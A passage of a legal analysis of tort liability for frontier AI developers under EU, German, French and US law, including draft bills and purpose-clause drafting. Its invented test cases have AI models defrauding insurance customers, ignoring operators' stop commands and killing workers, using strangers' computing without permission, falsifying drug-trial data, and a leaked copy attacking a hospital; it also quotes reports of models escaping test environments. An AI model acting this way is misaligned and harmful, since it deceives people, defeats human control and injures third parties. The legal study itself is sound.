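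The wider search matters for harms that nobody named in advance, because an injured person could argue that the developer should have found the risk during that search, as they could under an open-ended red-teaming duty. The range of risks is broad, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) mentions major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. A recital also provides for "purposive interpretation" because AI develops so quickly. But the purpose is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the recital does not extend the Code to every accident involving a frontier model.

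The Code is voluntary, so breaking it is not the same as breaking a mandatory requirement. Article 55 lets providers show that they comply with the Act either by using the Code or in another way. A victim would therefore use the Code as evidence of what Article 55 requires. This is less direct than in California, where a developer that fails to follow its own framework breaches SB 53.

### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

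The EU also considered a law to help victims who bring fault-based claims, which the directive on defective products does not cover. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* contains the text of Article 4, which would have required courts to presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did, if the victim could show that:

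1. the defendant had breached a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred";
2. the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, or its failure to produce one;
3. the output, or the lack of it, had led to the damage.

The defendant could have rebutted the presumption. The European Commission gave two reasons why failing to file required documents with an authority would not be enough in a claim for physical injury. Under recital 22, the claim would fail the first condition because the filing duty is not directly intended to protect people from injury. Under recital 25, it would also fail the second because an unfiled document is unlikely to affect how an AI system behaves. By contrast, if someone uses a system outside its permitted area and it hurts a person there, the breach probably influenced what happened.

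This separation is sensible because a court that relied only on purpose might have to stretch the meaning of a filing rule to decide a case that depends on causation. But the second condition would have caused difficulties for testing duties. A skipped test changes a model's output only if somebody would have acted on the result, so the victim would still have needed some evidence of what the developer would have done with it.

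The word "directly" made the purpose test stricter than the one in the Product Liability Directive. For claims against providers of high-risk systems, the proposal also limited the presumption to breaches of duties on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and corrective action. These did not include duties on general-purpose models, which were not yet part of the AI Act proposal. In 2024 a study for the European Parliament recommended extending the liability proposal to those models.

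The proposal would have excluded some of the harms discussed here. The Commission saw no need to cover cases in which an AI system only informs or advises a person, whose decision then causes the damage. The patients' claims in the invented case of the falsified trial might have failed for this reason, since regulators read the altered results and approved the drug.

According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's committee on the internal market called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025. The Commission had already announced that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so in October 2025. The withdrawal is worst for victims with purely financial losses, because the Product Liability Directive doesn't compensate them. The proposal could have helped them wherever national law recognised their claim, but they now have to rely on national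 rules of causation.

### Rules that protect individuals in German law

Section 823(1) of the German civil code protects life, body, health, freedom and property against careless injury. A victim who has lost only money usually has to rely on section 823(2), which applies if the defendant breached a statute that protects individuals. Under the conditions that the Bundesgerichtshof set out in the implant litigation, which apply here too, this protection must be more than a side effect of the statute, and a right to damages must fit the liability system.

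Many rules benefit everyone without protecting anyone in particular. A law requiring developers to report their electricity use might help the government plan power stations, but a household that suffered a blackout could probably not sue a developer for failing to report. A patient harmed when a model cut off a hospital's power would probably have a stronger claim under a law requiring developers to prevent that. The AI Act is somewhere in between. It mentions health, safety and fundamental rights, which belong to individuals, but in its 2026 amendment the European Union described the Act as protecting "public interests" in those areas.

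That phrase does not rule out claims by victims, because a public interest in health can include the health of each person, and the Bundesgerichtshof accepts that a rule can protect both the public and individuals. The Commission pointed out in the recitals to the abandoned liability proposal that the AI Act's requirements do not themselves provide compensation, but that does not settle whether national courts can base compensation on a breach.

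### What changed after the Mercedes case

A dispute about car exhausts made German courts more willing to read EU rules as protecting individuals. In *QB v Mercedes-Benz* (2023), the buyer of a used diesel car complained about software that reduced exhaust cleaning at certain outside temperatures. EU law prohibited such software unless an exception applied. The Bundesgerichtshof had previously held that the vehicle approval rules did not protect a buyer's interest in avoiding an unwanted purchase.

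The Court of Justice held that such rules protect individual buyers as well as the public. As Sierek explains, it relied on the manufacturer's duty to supply each car with a certificate stating that the car complied with the rules. This certificate created a "direct link" between the manufacturer and the buyer, and member states had to give the buyer a right to compensation. In June 2023 the Bundesgerichtshof accepted that careless manufacturers could be liable under section 823(2), and set damages at 5% to 15% of the purchase price.

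The result is encouraging for people who want to rely on the AI Act, because a rule whose most obvious purpose was cleaner air also protected buyers' money. But people injured by an AI model rarely receive a certificate from its developer. Article 55 requires developers to give information to the AI Office, and a passer-by hurt by a robot may never have heard of the company whose model controlled it.

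The decision is also difficult to reconcile with *Schmitt*, in which protecting patients was not enough to give them a right to damages under EU law. Sierek's explanation is that such a right depends on whether EU law would be effective without private claims. In his view, member states generally have to allow compensation if authorities would struggle to discover breaches, or if a law creates duties between private parties that would not be effective without such claims. He thinks many provisions of the AI Act meet these conditions. His examples do not include Article 55, but he does not present them as a complete list.

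The Wolters Kluwer article makes a similar argument about copyright. It argues that authors should be able to sue under section 823(2) because authorities probably could not keep track of every violation of their rights. The argument is weaker for Article 55, because the AI Office has to supervise only a small number of frontier developers. It still applies to some extent, because an outsider may find it hard to notice that a developer ran a required test carelessly or ignored the result.

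### Whether strangers could sue for financial losses

Even if EU law requires some form of compensation, Sierek thinks German courts can choose who receives it. His example is Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Most German commentators consider this a statute that protects outsiders too. Sierek accepts that it benefits outsiders, but would not let them claim for financial losses under section 823(2). Nothing in the Act suggests that legislators wanted such claims, and allowing them could make providers liable to an unlimited number of people for losses that providers could hardly estimate in advance.

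He would instead leave enforcement to the provider's business customers, who can sue for breach of contract. They are likely to suffer losses themselves, and EU law requires only a reasonable minimum of effectiveness. He also worries that a flood of claims under new and unclear rules would discourage companies from offering lawful products.

This works reasonably well for the insurance fraud, because the insurer has a contract with the developer and a reason to sue if the model's lies expose it to claims from customers. It works badly for the stranger with the computing bill, because the model's user may have lost nothing, or may even have benefited from the unauthorised work. In that case, nobody with a contract has a reason to sue. Under Sierek's own test of effectiveness, the stranger then has a decent argument for a claim in tort, though a court might still reject it to limit liability.

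Sierek's objection is about financial losses and is much weaker for injuries. A victim who was physically hurt can usually rely on section 823(1) anyway, by proving that the developer was careless. Article 55 would then be evidence of what a careful developer should have done. The German debate about protective statutes therefore matters most for people whom the Product Liability Directive excludes.

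### France

Article 1240 of the French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault harms someone else to compensate them. It doesn't list protected interests, and French courts generally treat the breach of a statutory duty as a fault without asking whether the duty was meant to prevent the kind of loss that occurred, so the French courts in the implant litigation did not have to decide whom TÜV's duties protected. The owner of the sheep in *Gorris v. Scott* would probably have had a good claim in France.

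French courts limit liability mainly by requiring that the loss be certain and a sufficiently direct result of the fault. A judge can reject a claim as too remote, so some claims that fail the purpose test in Germany would fail in France for remoteness. But French law has no general rule against compensating purely financial loss, and courts can award part of a loss when a fault deprived the victim of a real chance to avoid it. A victim who had a 42% chance of being saved by a required test might therefore recover some compensation in France, while a court that required a probability above 50% would award nothing.

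The difference matters because, under the EU's rules on conflicts between national laws, courts usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. The same breach could therefore lead to compensation for damage in Lyon but not in Munich.

### The five cases in Europe

The table applies to cases in which the developer put its model on the EU market after 8 December 2026 and omitted a test or precaution that Article 55 required. The German column covers claims based on fault.

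| Case | Product Liability Directive | German law |
|---|---|---|
| *Fraud* | Fails, because the customers lost only money | Probably fails, because a weapons test is not meant to protect customers' money |
| *Three deaths* | Strong, because the model overrode its operators and people died | Strong if the developer was careless |
| *Computing bill* | Fails, because the loss is purely financial | Uncertain, and probably weak |
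| *Falsified trial* | Possible, but causation and the nature of the defect are disputed | Possible if the developer was careless |
| *Leaked weights* | Strong if the model was already on the market | Strong if the developer's security was careless |

The families of the chemical workers may not need the AI Act. They can argue that ignoring a stop command is an obvious malfunction, and that deaths are a typical result of losing control of equipment at a chemical plant. If they do rely on Article 55, they can cite loss of control as one of the Code's specified risks, and they do not have to meet a magnitude threshold. The plant's owner could not use the directive to recover the cost of damaged machinery, because the owner is a company and used the machinery only for work.

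In the falsified trial, the developer would point to a recital under which information is not a product, and could argue that its model merely supplied false information about a drug. The patients would answer that the model is software and that it altered the data while carrying out its task. They would also have to prove that the alterations led to the drug's approval and their injuries, though the presumption for excessive difficulty might help them. The developer couldn't reduce its liability to them by blaming the drug company for failing to check, because the directive does not allow a reduction based on a third party's conduct.

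The leaked weights raise a problem that did not arise under SB 53, because the directive gives a manufacturer a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. If the developer was already selling access to the model in Europe, the defence fails, and the copy's attack on the hospital looks like dangerous behaviour by a product on the market. If the weights belonged to an unreleased model, the patients would have to show that the developer had put it into service by using it commercially within the EU. A developer that had used the model only in California would probably escape liability under the directive, even though Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale. The patients would then need to prove under national law that the developer's security was careless.

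The insurance customers might cite the Code's reference to harmful manipulation, but the developer skipped a test for weapons, not manipulation, and the directive would exclude their financial losses either way. They and the stranger with the computing bill would do better under French law, where they could argue that the developer's breach was a fault and that it cost them money. The stranger has the stronger claim, because the test skipped in the stranger's case was designed to detect the behaviour that ran up the bill. The customers would have to persuade the court that their losses followed directly enough from a missing weapons test, even though the insurer had chosen to let the model sell its policies.

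## Liability that does not depend on a rule's purpose

A victim who fails the purpose test may still have a case, because several kinds of claim do not require a breached safety rule. People already bring such claims over chatbots. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists some of the first major suits, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in a federal court in Florida, and *Raine v. OpenAI*, which began in a California court in August 2025. Both concern teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with a chatbot. SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026, so neither family could base its original claim on a breach of it.

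The Raine family's complaint instead combines product liability with negligence. It alleges that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI did not warn users of the danger, and that the company was careless in both the design and the warnings. In 2025, the judge in *Garcia* let most of the claims proceed, which meant they were legally adequate if the family in that case could prove the facts, something it had not yet had to do. Neither family needed a breached safety rule to sue, though one might have made carelessness easier to prove.

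### The breached rule as evidence

In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim must prove carelessness without any presumption, and the harm-within-the-risk test still applies. Some courts let the jury consider the breached rule anyway, as Linde did with the rule on reversing alarms.

How much this helps depends on the danger the rule addressed. In the hypothetical case of the three deaths, a court might hold that the law's precautions against losing control were meant to prevent only catastrophes. The families could still tell the jury that the legislature expected developers to take those precautions, and that they would have prevented this accident. A careful developer would want its model to obey a shutdown command even if only three workers were at risk. By contrast, evidence that a developer skipped a weapons test does little to show how much care it should take to protect insurance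 customers, and a judge might exclude that evidence as more confusing than useful.

Obeying a narrow rule does not protect the developer either. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, unless the legislature has decided otherwise.

The main objection to relying on ordinary negligence is that victims may be unable to prove carelessness. They usually need an expert to explain what the developer should have done, and Ramakrishnan points out that many of the people qualified to do this have worked for the leading developers. Some probably still own shares in them. Independent testing organisations need developers' permission to study their models, which gives these organisations a reason not to testify against them. Victims can demand a developer's internal documents, but they still need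 an expert to explain them to a jury.

### When a model behaves like a wrongdoer

Ramakrishnan's answer is a malfunction doctrine for negligence. A victim would have to show that the model malfunctioned, and he suggests two ways of defining this:

- the model acted much as a human might, and its conduct would have been seriously unlawful and injurious if a human had done it;
- the model violated a clear safety expectation held by its user or by other people.

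Proof of either would satisfy the victim's burden of production on carelessness, the duty to present enough evidence for a jury to consider the question. The jury could then find the developer careless without expert testimony or other evidence of carelessness, but it would not have to. The developer could argue that careful testing would not have revealed the problem, and the victim would still need to prove the other elements of the claim. This approach is weaker than the European presumption for obvious malfunctions, which requires the manufacturer to disprove a defect.

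Courts already use a similar doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident of a type that ordinarily happens because someone in the defendant's position was careless. Many states also let a jury infer a product defect from a clear malfunction. Ramakrishnan wants a more specific rule for AI because judges would otherwise have to decide, with little experience, which kinds of model behaviour ordinarily result from carelessness.

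The doctrine would help the families of people whom a chatbot had encouraged to kill themselves, because such encouragement violates a clear safety expectation. It would also help claimants in three of the five invented cases, because a model that overrides its operators, falsifies a drug trial or disables a hospital's equipment has plainly malfunctioned under at least one of the definitions. None of these claimants would have to show the purpose of a safety statute.

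A developer could object that even a careful company may release a model that occasionally does something terrible. Jurors who hear about a dead teenager may pay little attention to the company's testing records, and the doctrine could become strict liability in practice. But the developer has those records and the staff to explain them, and the victim has neither, which is a good reason to make the developer give an account of its testing. Juries might still treat every malfunction as proof of carelessness, so judges would have to be willing to overturn verdicts that no reasonable jury could have reached.

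An alternative is vicarious liability, which would make developers liable for their models as employers are for their employees. Ramakrishnan argues that this is the wrong test. Suppose a user tells one of a company's chatbots something that suggests she is suicidal. A week later she asks a different chatbot on the same website about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. The second chatbot had no information about the first conversation, so it may have behaved reasonably. But the company could have monitored both conversations, and it is hard to see why its liability should depend on which model she used.

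### Money and distress

The malfunction doctrine helps a victim prove carelessness, but the insurance customers and the stranger with the computing bill must first show that they were owed a duty, and there is no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which a lender lost money by relying on a report that accountants had carelessly prepared on a client's finances. The lender had no contract with the accountants, and Cardozo refused to hold the accountants liable for their carelessness.

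Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and makes what sound like market predictions. Someone who loses money by following them cannot sue the trader. Under the present rules, a developer whose model defrauds a stranger is in much the same position as the trader, though most people would see an obvious difference.

He proposes that developers should have a duty to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. He rejects broader duties. A general duty not to cause emotional distress might make a company liable for retiring a chatbot its users loved, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-4o in 2025. If everyone had a duty not to help others commit fraud, a programming teacher could be sued over a former student's crimes.

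Several arguments support the narrower duty. Developers have publicly committed to governments to guard against such behaviour, partly for the benefit of potential victims. People who deal with a model depend on its developer's care and can do little to verify that care. Most importantly, the developer did more than a teacher who instructs a student, because it made the agent.

The best American precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim that an investment bank had carelessly supervised an employee who defrauded outsiders. A dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely financial, but the majority emphasised that the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. The insurance customers could cite the case to argue that the developer should have known its model lied. The comparison is weaker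 if the developer's only warning would have come from a weapons test it never ran.

The customers' claim fits Ramakrishnan's duty well, because a human who lied about an insurance policy to make a sale would be committing fraud. The customers would have to show that they reasonably believed what the model told them. Ramakrishnan is less sure that unreasonably credulous people should be compensated, since this might expose developers to claims from an unlimited number of people.

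The computing bill is a harder case. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar example, in which a model repeatedly enters someone's database and does no damage, but the owner has to spend money investigating. A human who did this might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law. Tort law offers no remedy, so a court would have to create a new duty based on that statute. The stranger's argument is at least as good, because the model used computing time that the stranger had to pay for.

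Judges may reply that such a large change is a job for legislatures, and they may worry about unlimited liability. Ramakrishnan's duty would reduce that risk by covering only conduct as serious as fraud, but a widely used model could still defraud thousands of people. That is a reason to take more care before releasing the model, though it might also make a court hesitate to recognize the duty.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

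Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but they note that courts rarely add to the list and usually do not hold the maker of a dangerous object strictly liable once the object has left the maker's control.

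The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill that would make the decision for them. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published it in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. The bill declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and gives victims a private right of action. They would have to prove that a frontier model caused at least one of the following:

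- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

Claimants would not have to prove carelessness, a defect or the breach of any rule. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. This would go further than California's AB 316, which still lets developers argue that they were careful.

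The bill therefore limits liability largely through a magnitude threshold, rather than the purpose test used elsewhere, and the threshold clearly applies to the harm that occurred. The families of the three chemical workers would lose unless the accident also disrupted critical infrastructure. However, the bill adds up deaths caused by one developer's models over twelve months, whereas SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident. If the developer's models had killed 97 other people in unrelated accidents that year, the three families could apparently recover under the bill too.

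The bill would cover the patients in the falsified trial only if at least 500 people had been substantially injured or 100 had died, which is possible for a widely prescribed drug. The patients in the leaked-weights case would have to show that disabling one hospital's equipment was a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill would not cover the insurance customers or the stranger.

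Some limits on the type of harm may still apply. At common law, strict liability for a dangerous activity covers only the kind of harm that makes it dangerous, so a company that stores dynamite is not strictly liable if someone trips over a crate. A developer could argue that the bill adopts this limit by using the common law's category. Victims would reply that the bill makes developers liable for "all catastrophic harm". If a developer has released a model's weights to the public, it would be liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after the release, so courts would again have to decide how precisely to describe what was foreseeable.

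The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. Ramakrishnan objects that negligence takes better account than strict liability of a model's benefits to people who never pay for it. If a model helps scientists find a cheap treatment, most of the benefit goes to patients, but a strictly liable developer would pay for every catastrophe the same model caused. The developer might then hold back a model that was good for society overall.

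A supporter could answer that the threshold limits the bill to disasters, and that the people who benefit from a model should compensate its victims. But catastrophic damages may exceed everything the developer owns. Ramakrishnan points out that a company facing a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. This can also happen under negligence, but less often, because a careful company is less likely to have to pay. Compulsory insurance would help, but the institute itself doubts that insurers could cover losses on this scale.

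### Bills with no death toll

A companion proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, sets no minimum size for the harm. It would classify frontier models as products and cover harmful outputs whether or not anyone foresaw them. The victim would still have to prove a defect under state law. When deciding whether there was a defect, a court would have to consider the quality of the developer's evaluations and red-teaming, and it could hold a developer's failure to produce records against it. A missing test would therefore be relevant even if no statute required it, which would help the workers' families and both groups of patients. Financial losses would remain difficult to recover, because American product liability law seldom covers them without injury or property damage.

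A law can classify AI models as products and still require proof of fault. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory Regime* (2025), the federal AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products but hold developers liable when their failure to take reasonable care was a proximate cause of harm. Courts would still have to decide whether the harm came from the risk that made the developer's conduct careless.

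The SAFE AI Act may go furthest. Its discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The computing bill fits that description almost exactly. When the sponsors released an outline in November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quoted Jacobs's complaint that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". So the sponsors had in mind at least some accidents much smaller than a catastrophe.

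If the victim only had to prove an unintended action and the resulting loss, including financial loss, the rule could apply to all five cases. If the victim also had to prove carelessness, the rule would mainly help people with financial losses, by giving them a duty to rely on. The developer might argue that the chemical workers were not third parties because their employer was using the model. It would also object that "unintended" covers trivial mistakes and faults that no test could have found. Supporters could reply that when a criminal misuses a model, the victim can at least sue the criminal. When nobody intended the harm, there may be no one to sue but the developer and the user, and the developer usually knows more about how the model behaves.

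Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, another federal proposal with a similar aim, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 2026).

### What the purpose test still decides

The table leaves out the SAFE AI Act because its effect depends heavily on what victims would have to prove. The third column assumes that courts adopt both of Ramakrishnan's proposals.

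| Case | Ordinary negligence today | With Ramakrishnan's proposals | Strict liability for catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fraud* | Probably fails, because the loss is purely financial | Can reach a jury if the customers reasonably believed the model | Fails |
| *Three deaths* | Strong if the families can prove carelessness | Can reach a jury without an expert on carelessness | Usually fails, because too few people died |
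| *Computing bill* | Probably fails, because the loss is purely financial | Uncertain, because it needs a duty based on computer crime law | Fails |
| *Falsified trial* | Possible, but carelessness may be hard to prove | Can reach a jury without an expert on carelessness | Succeeds only if the drug harmed enough people |
| *Leaked weights* | Strong if the developer's security was careless | Can reach a jury without an expert on carelessness | Depends on whether the hospital counts as critical infrastructure |

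For people with physical injuries, the purpose test mostly affects who has to prove carelessness, but that can still decide a case. Suppose the experts on each side are equally convincing about whether a reasonable developer would have checked that operators could shut the model down. In ordinary negligence, the workers' families lose because they have the burden of proof. If they pass the purpose test in California, the developer has that burden, so the families win on the same evidence. The malfunction doctrine would let their case reach the jury, but jurors who thought the evidence was evenly balanced would still have to find for the developer.

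The burden of proof also affects which claims lawyers will accept. If expert evidence on carelessness costs $500,000 and the damages for an injury are $300,000, few lawyers would take the case without a presumption of carelessness. A family suing over a death could more easily justify the expense.

For people who have lost only money, the usual obstacle is that the defendant owed them no duty, and passing the purpose test may not remove it. The purpose test decides the claim if a court is willing to base a new duty on the statute, because the statute then sets the duty's limits. The stranger could win such a claim if the legislature required the omitted test to protect other people's computers from unauthorised use. The insurance customers would still have to show that a weapons test was meant to protect them.

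## How to write the purpose of an AI safety duty

The insurance customers have to argue about the purpose of the weapons test because nobody wrote it down. A legislature can shorten such arguments with a purpose clause, a provision stating which harms a duty is meant to prevent and whom it protects. The table lists the main choices in writing a purpose clause and the invented cases each choice affects most.

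| Choice | Narrow option | Broad option | Cases most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | Death and physical injury | Property, data and money as well | *Fraud*, *Computing bill* |
| People | The developer's customers | Anyone the model harms | *Computing bill*, *Leaked weights* |
| Description of the danger | An outcome or a mechanism | A source, such as unintended model behaviour | *Falsified trial*, *Leaked weights* |
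| List of dangers | Closed | Open | *Falsified trial* |
| Magnitude threshold | Limits which harms count | Decides only who must comply | *Three deaths* |
| Effect of a breach | Fines only | A presumption of carelessness or a right to sue | All five |

Life and physical safety are easy to include, because developers already owe a duty of care to people they might injure. Courts are much less willing to protect people from financial loss, so a legislature that wants the duty to cover it should say so. The clause can protect people whom a model deceives, or whose property it uses without permission, and still exclude a shop that loses sales because a model has attacked its bank.

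A drafter could describe the danger in the leaked-weights case by its outcome (hospital equipment fails), its mechanism (someone copies the weights) or its source (a copy of the model runs beyond the developer's control). Describing the outcome requires predicting it. Describing the mechanism gives engineers clear guidance but leaves out harm that comes about in another way. For misalignment, the source is usually the best choice, because unexpected harms may have nothing in common except the model's behaviour.

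Magnitude thresholds are useful for deciding which developers must comply, or when a government may intervene. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that would let the government block the launch of a model that poses a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. It makes sense to reserve such a drastic power for large dangers, but not to use the same numbers to decide whether three families receive compensation. A drafter can separate compliance from liability by adding one sentence: "The threshold determines who must comply and does not limit the harms that this duty is meant to prevent."

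### Why "including but not limited to" may fail

If a drafter lists the obvious harms after the words "including but not limited to", the clause may still not cover unexpected ones, because courts often read general words in light of the examples beside them. Lawyers call this principle *ejusdem generis*, which means "of the same kind".

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) illustrates the principle with a zoo that forbids visitors to pet or feed the animals, yell or throw objects at them, or "otherwise disturb them". Someone who eats lunch in front of a hungry gorilla may well disturb it, but they have not broken the rule, because all the listed examples involve direct interaction with the animals.

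Prosecutors had charged Fischer over the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The statute punished anyone who destroyed or altered records to keep them out of an official proceeding, and anyone who "otherwise obstructs" one. By six votes to three, the court held that the second part covers only interference with evidence and other things used in the proceeding. It noted that Congress had wanted to close a loophole exposed by the Enron accounting scandal, and doubted that Congress had also created a much wider crime. A judge might reason similarly about an AI law passed after a scare over biological weapons, but courts have more reason to be cautious when a broad reading could send someone to prison.

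The Supreme Court of California's *Dyna-Med, Inc. v. Fair Employment & Housing Com* (1987) is more relevant to SB 53, because the law in that case also required courts to interpret it liberally. An employee settled a discrimination complaint against Dyna-Med, which fired her about five hours later. A state commission ordered the company to pay her lost wages and $7,500 in punitive damages. The law allowed the commission to order remedies "including, but not limited to" hiring, reinstatement and promotion, with or without back pay. The court accepted that this phrase allows remedies beyond those listed, but held that they must correct a wrong, as the listed ones do. Punitive damages are a punishment, so the commission could not award them.

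Courts do not always read lists this way. In *American National Insurance Co.*, five years before *Dyna-Med*, the Supreme Court of California considered a law that gave examples of physical handicaps. The employer argued that the law covered other conditions only if they resembled the examples, but the court called that principle "useless in this case". One difference is that the judges in *Dyna-Med* considered punitive damages an extraordinary power, which a legislature would normally grant expressly. A judge might think the same about a large new liability for AI developers.

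The problem also affects private documents such as safety frameworks. Adams Drafting's *Another Case Holding that “Including But Not Limited To” Is Restrictive* describes a case in which the court limited an insurance policy's exclusion for earth movement damage to natural events, because the examples listed were natural. This case is weaker evidence than the statutory ones, since courts tend to read exclusions in the policyholder's favour anyway. According to LawProse, which teaches legal drafting, some courts have treated "including" as the start of a complete list.

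The scope of a law can depend heavily on what a judge thinks its examples have in common. *The Association Game* (Ziemnick, 2025) notes that a common theme can be hard to identify, and that some scholars think searching for one lets judges apply their own policy preferences. Suppose an AI law lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, followed by "other serious harms". A judge could decide that the listed examples all threaten national security, that they could all cause mass death, or simply that they all endanger life. The patients in the falsified trial would have a good case only under the last reading.

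A better approach is to put the general rule first, in words specific enough to stand alone, and then add varied examples. If a clause about "model behaviour that could injure people" mentions both an attack on a power station and an altered medical record, a judge cannot easily conclude that it covers only catastrophes. The drafter can also state that the examples do not limit the rule, though some judges may still give them weight.

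### What a breach should be worth in court

In section 2 of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act, Congress declared the aim of providing safe and healthful working conditions, so far as possible, for every working man and woman. This purpose covers any hazard at work, but it is less helpful to a visitor or a passer-by because it mentions only workers. An AI law could cover dangers just as broadly and protect every person. Deciding which harms a duty is meant to prevent still does not settle what an injured person can do about a breach.

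Congress dealt with compensation in a separate savings clause, a provision that preserves other law. Under the text in OSHA's *Applicability of This Act*, nothing in the Act may "enlarge or diminish or affect in any other manner" employers' existing liabilities for injuries to employees. An employer can argue that a presumption of carelessness would enlarge its liability. An employee can reply that it would not, because negligence per se was already part of the common law. American courts have disagreed about this, and using the same clause in an AI law would probably lead to the same dispute.

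The savings clause in SB 53 is better for victims because it preserves existing rights without forbidding courts from expanding them. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm is even clearer, since it describes its strict liability as "an additional basis for liability" and preserves negligence and product liability claims. The families of the three chemical workers would usually gain nothing from that bill, but they would keep their existing claims.

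The UK Parliament did the opposite in section 69 of the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*. Previously, someone harmed by a breach of health and safety regulations could usually sue for the breach itself, unless the regulations provided otherwise. Under section 69, a breach "shall not be actionable" unless regulations expressly allow it. According to the *Explanatory Notes*, the government was responding to a 2011 review by Professor Löfstedt, who thought it potentially unfair to make employers pay when they had done everything reasonable to protect their staff.

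A well-known example of that unfairness was *Stark v Post Office* (2000), in which part of a postman's bicycle gave way. The Post Office had to compensate him although it had maintained and checked the bicycle sensibly. Section 69 changed this, as the High Court of Justice explained in *Cockerill v CXK Ltd & Anor* (2018), a case about a careers adviser who fell down a step at work on 1 October 2013, the day the section took effect. The judge noted that employers must still obey the regulations, which remain relevant to what a reasonable employer would do, but an injured employee now has to prove that the employer was negligent. Mackley (2023), in *Annie Mackley considers the recent judgment of Lewin v Gray*, reports that other recent judgments also treat a breach as possible evidence of negligence rather than as negligence in itself.

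Section 69 limited compensation without changing the purpose of any safety duty. A legislature worried about lawsuits against AI developers could do the same. Limiting compensation openly is more honest than giving a duty an artificially narrow purpose, and it leaves regulators free to enforce the duty against every danger it addresses.

The UK government can also make exceptions to section 69 by regulation and attach a defence to them. An AI regulator with a similar power could begin by creating a direct right to sue for breach of precise duties, such as a duty to check that operators can shut a model down. It could leave vaguer duties without that right until developers and courts had more experience with them.

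Parliament applied the new rule only to breaches that occurred after section 69 took effect. A worker exposed to asbestos before then can still use the old rule, even if the cancer develops years later. An AI law needs a similar provision, because a developer may skip a test long before the model hurts anyone.

### Three sample clauses

The following three clauses are for a duty to evaluate a model and a duty to red-team it. They all use the same definition: "'Harm' means death, physical injury, damage to property or data, and financial loss to anyone whom a model deceives or whose property it uses without permission."

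- *Closed list.* "This duty protects every person from harm caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that its operators cannot stop."
- *List with a residual category.* "This duty protects every person from harm caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack, a model that its operators cannot stop, or any other dangerous model behaviour."
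- *Unintended behaviour.* "This duty protects every person from harm caused by model behaviour that the developer did not intend, whether or not anyone foresaw that behaviour."

To compare them, suppose the legislature had attached the same clause to whichever duty the developer broke, including the security rules in the leaked-weights case.

| Case | Closed list | List with a residual category | Unintended behaviour |
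|---|---|---|---|
| *Fraud* | Fails, because insurance fraud is not listed | Probably fails, because it is unlike the listed dangers | Passes |
| *Three deaths* | Passes, because the operators could not stop the model | Passes | Passes |
| *Computing bill* | Passes if unauthorised use of servers is a cyberattack | Probably passes, because it at least resembles a cyberattack | Passes |
| *Falsified trial* | Probably fails, because the drug company could have stopped the model | Uncertain, because it depends on what the listed dangers have in common | Passes |
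| *Leaked weights* | Passes, because the copy attacked the hospital's equipment | Passes | Passes |

The definition of harm matters as much as the list. Because the definition includes financial loss, the stranger with the computing bill has a good argument even under the closed list. If it didn't, the stranger's claim and the insurance customers' claims would fail under all three clauses.

The residual category gives little security to the patients in the falsified trial and little certainty to the developer. If the legislature wants to cover people like those patients, it should describe the danger by its source. If it doesn't want to cover them, a closed list is clearer.

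The word "intend" also causes two problems. A developer does not intend its model to give a bad recipe, so the third clause covers trivial mistakes as well as dangerous ones. In the insurance fraud case, the developer might argue that it intended the model to meet sales targets. The clause should therefore specify that the test is whether the developer intended the conduct that did the harm, in this case the lying.

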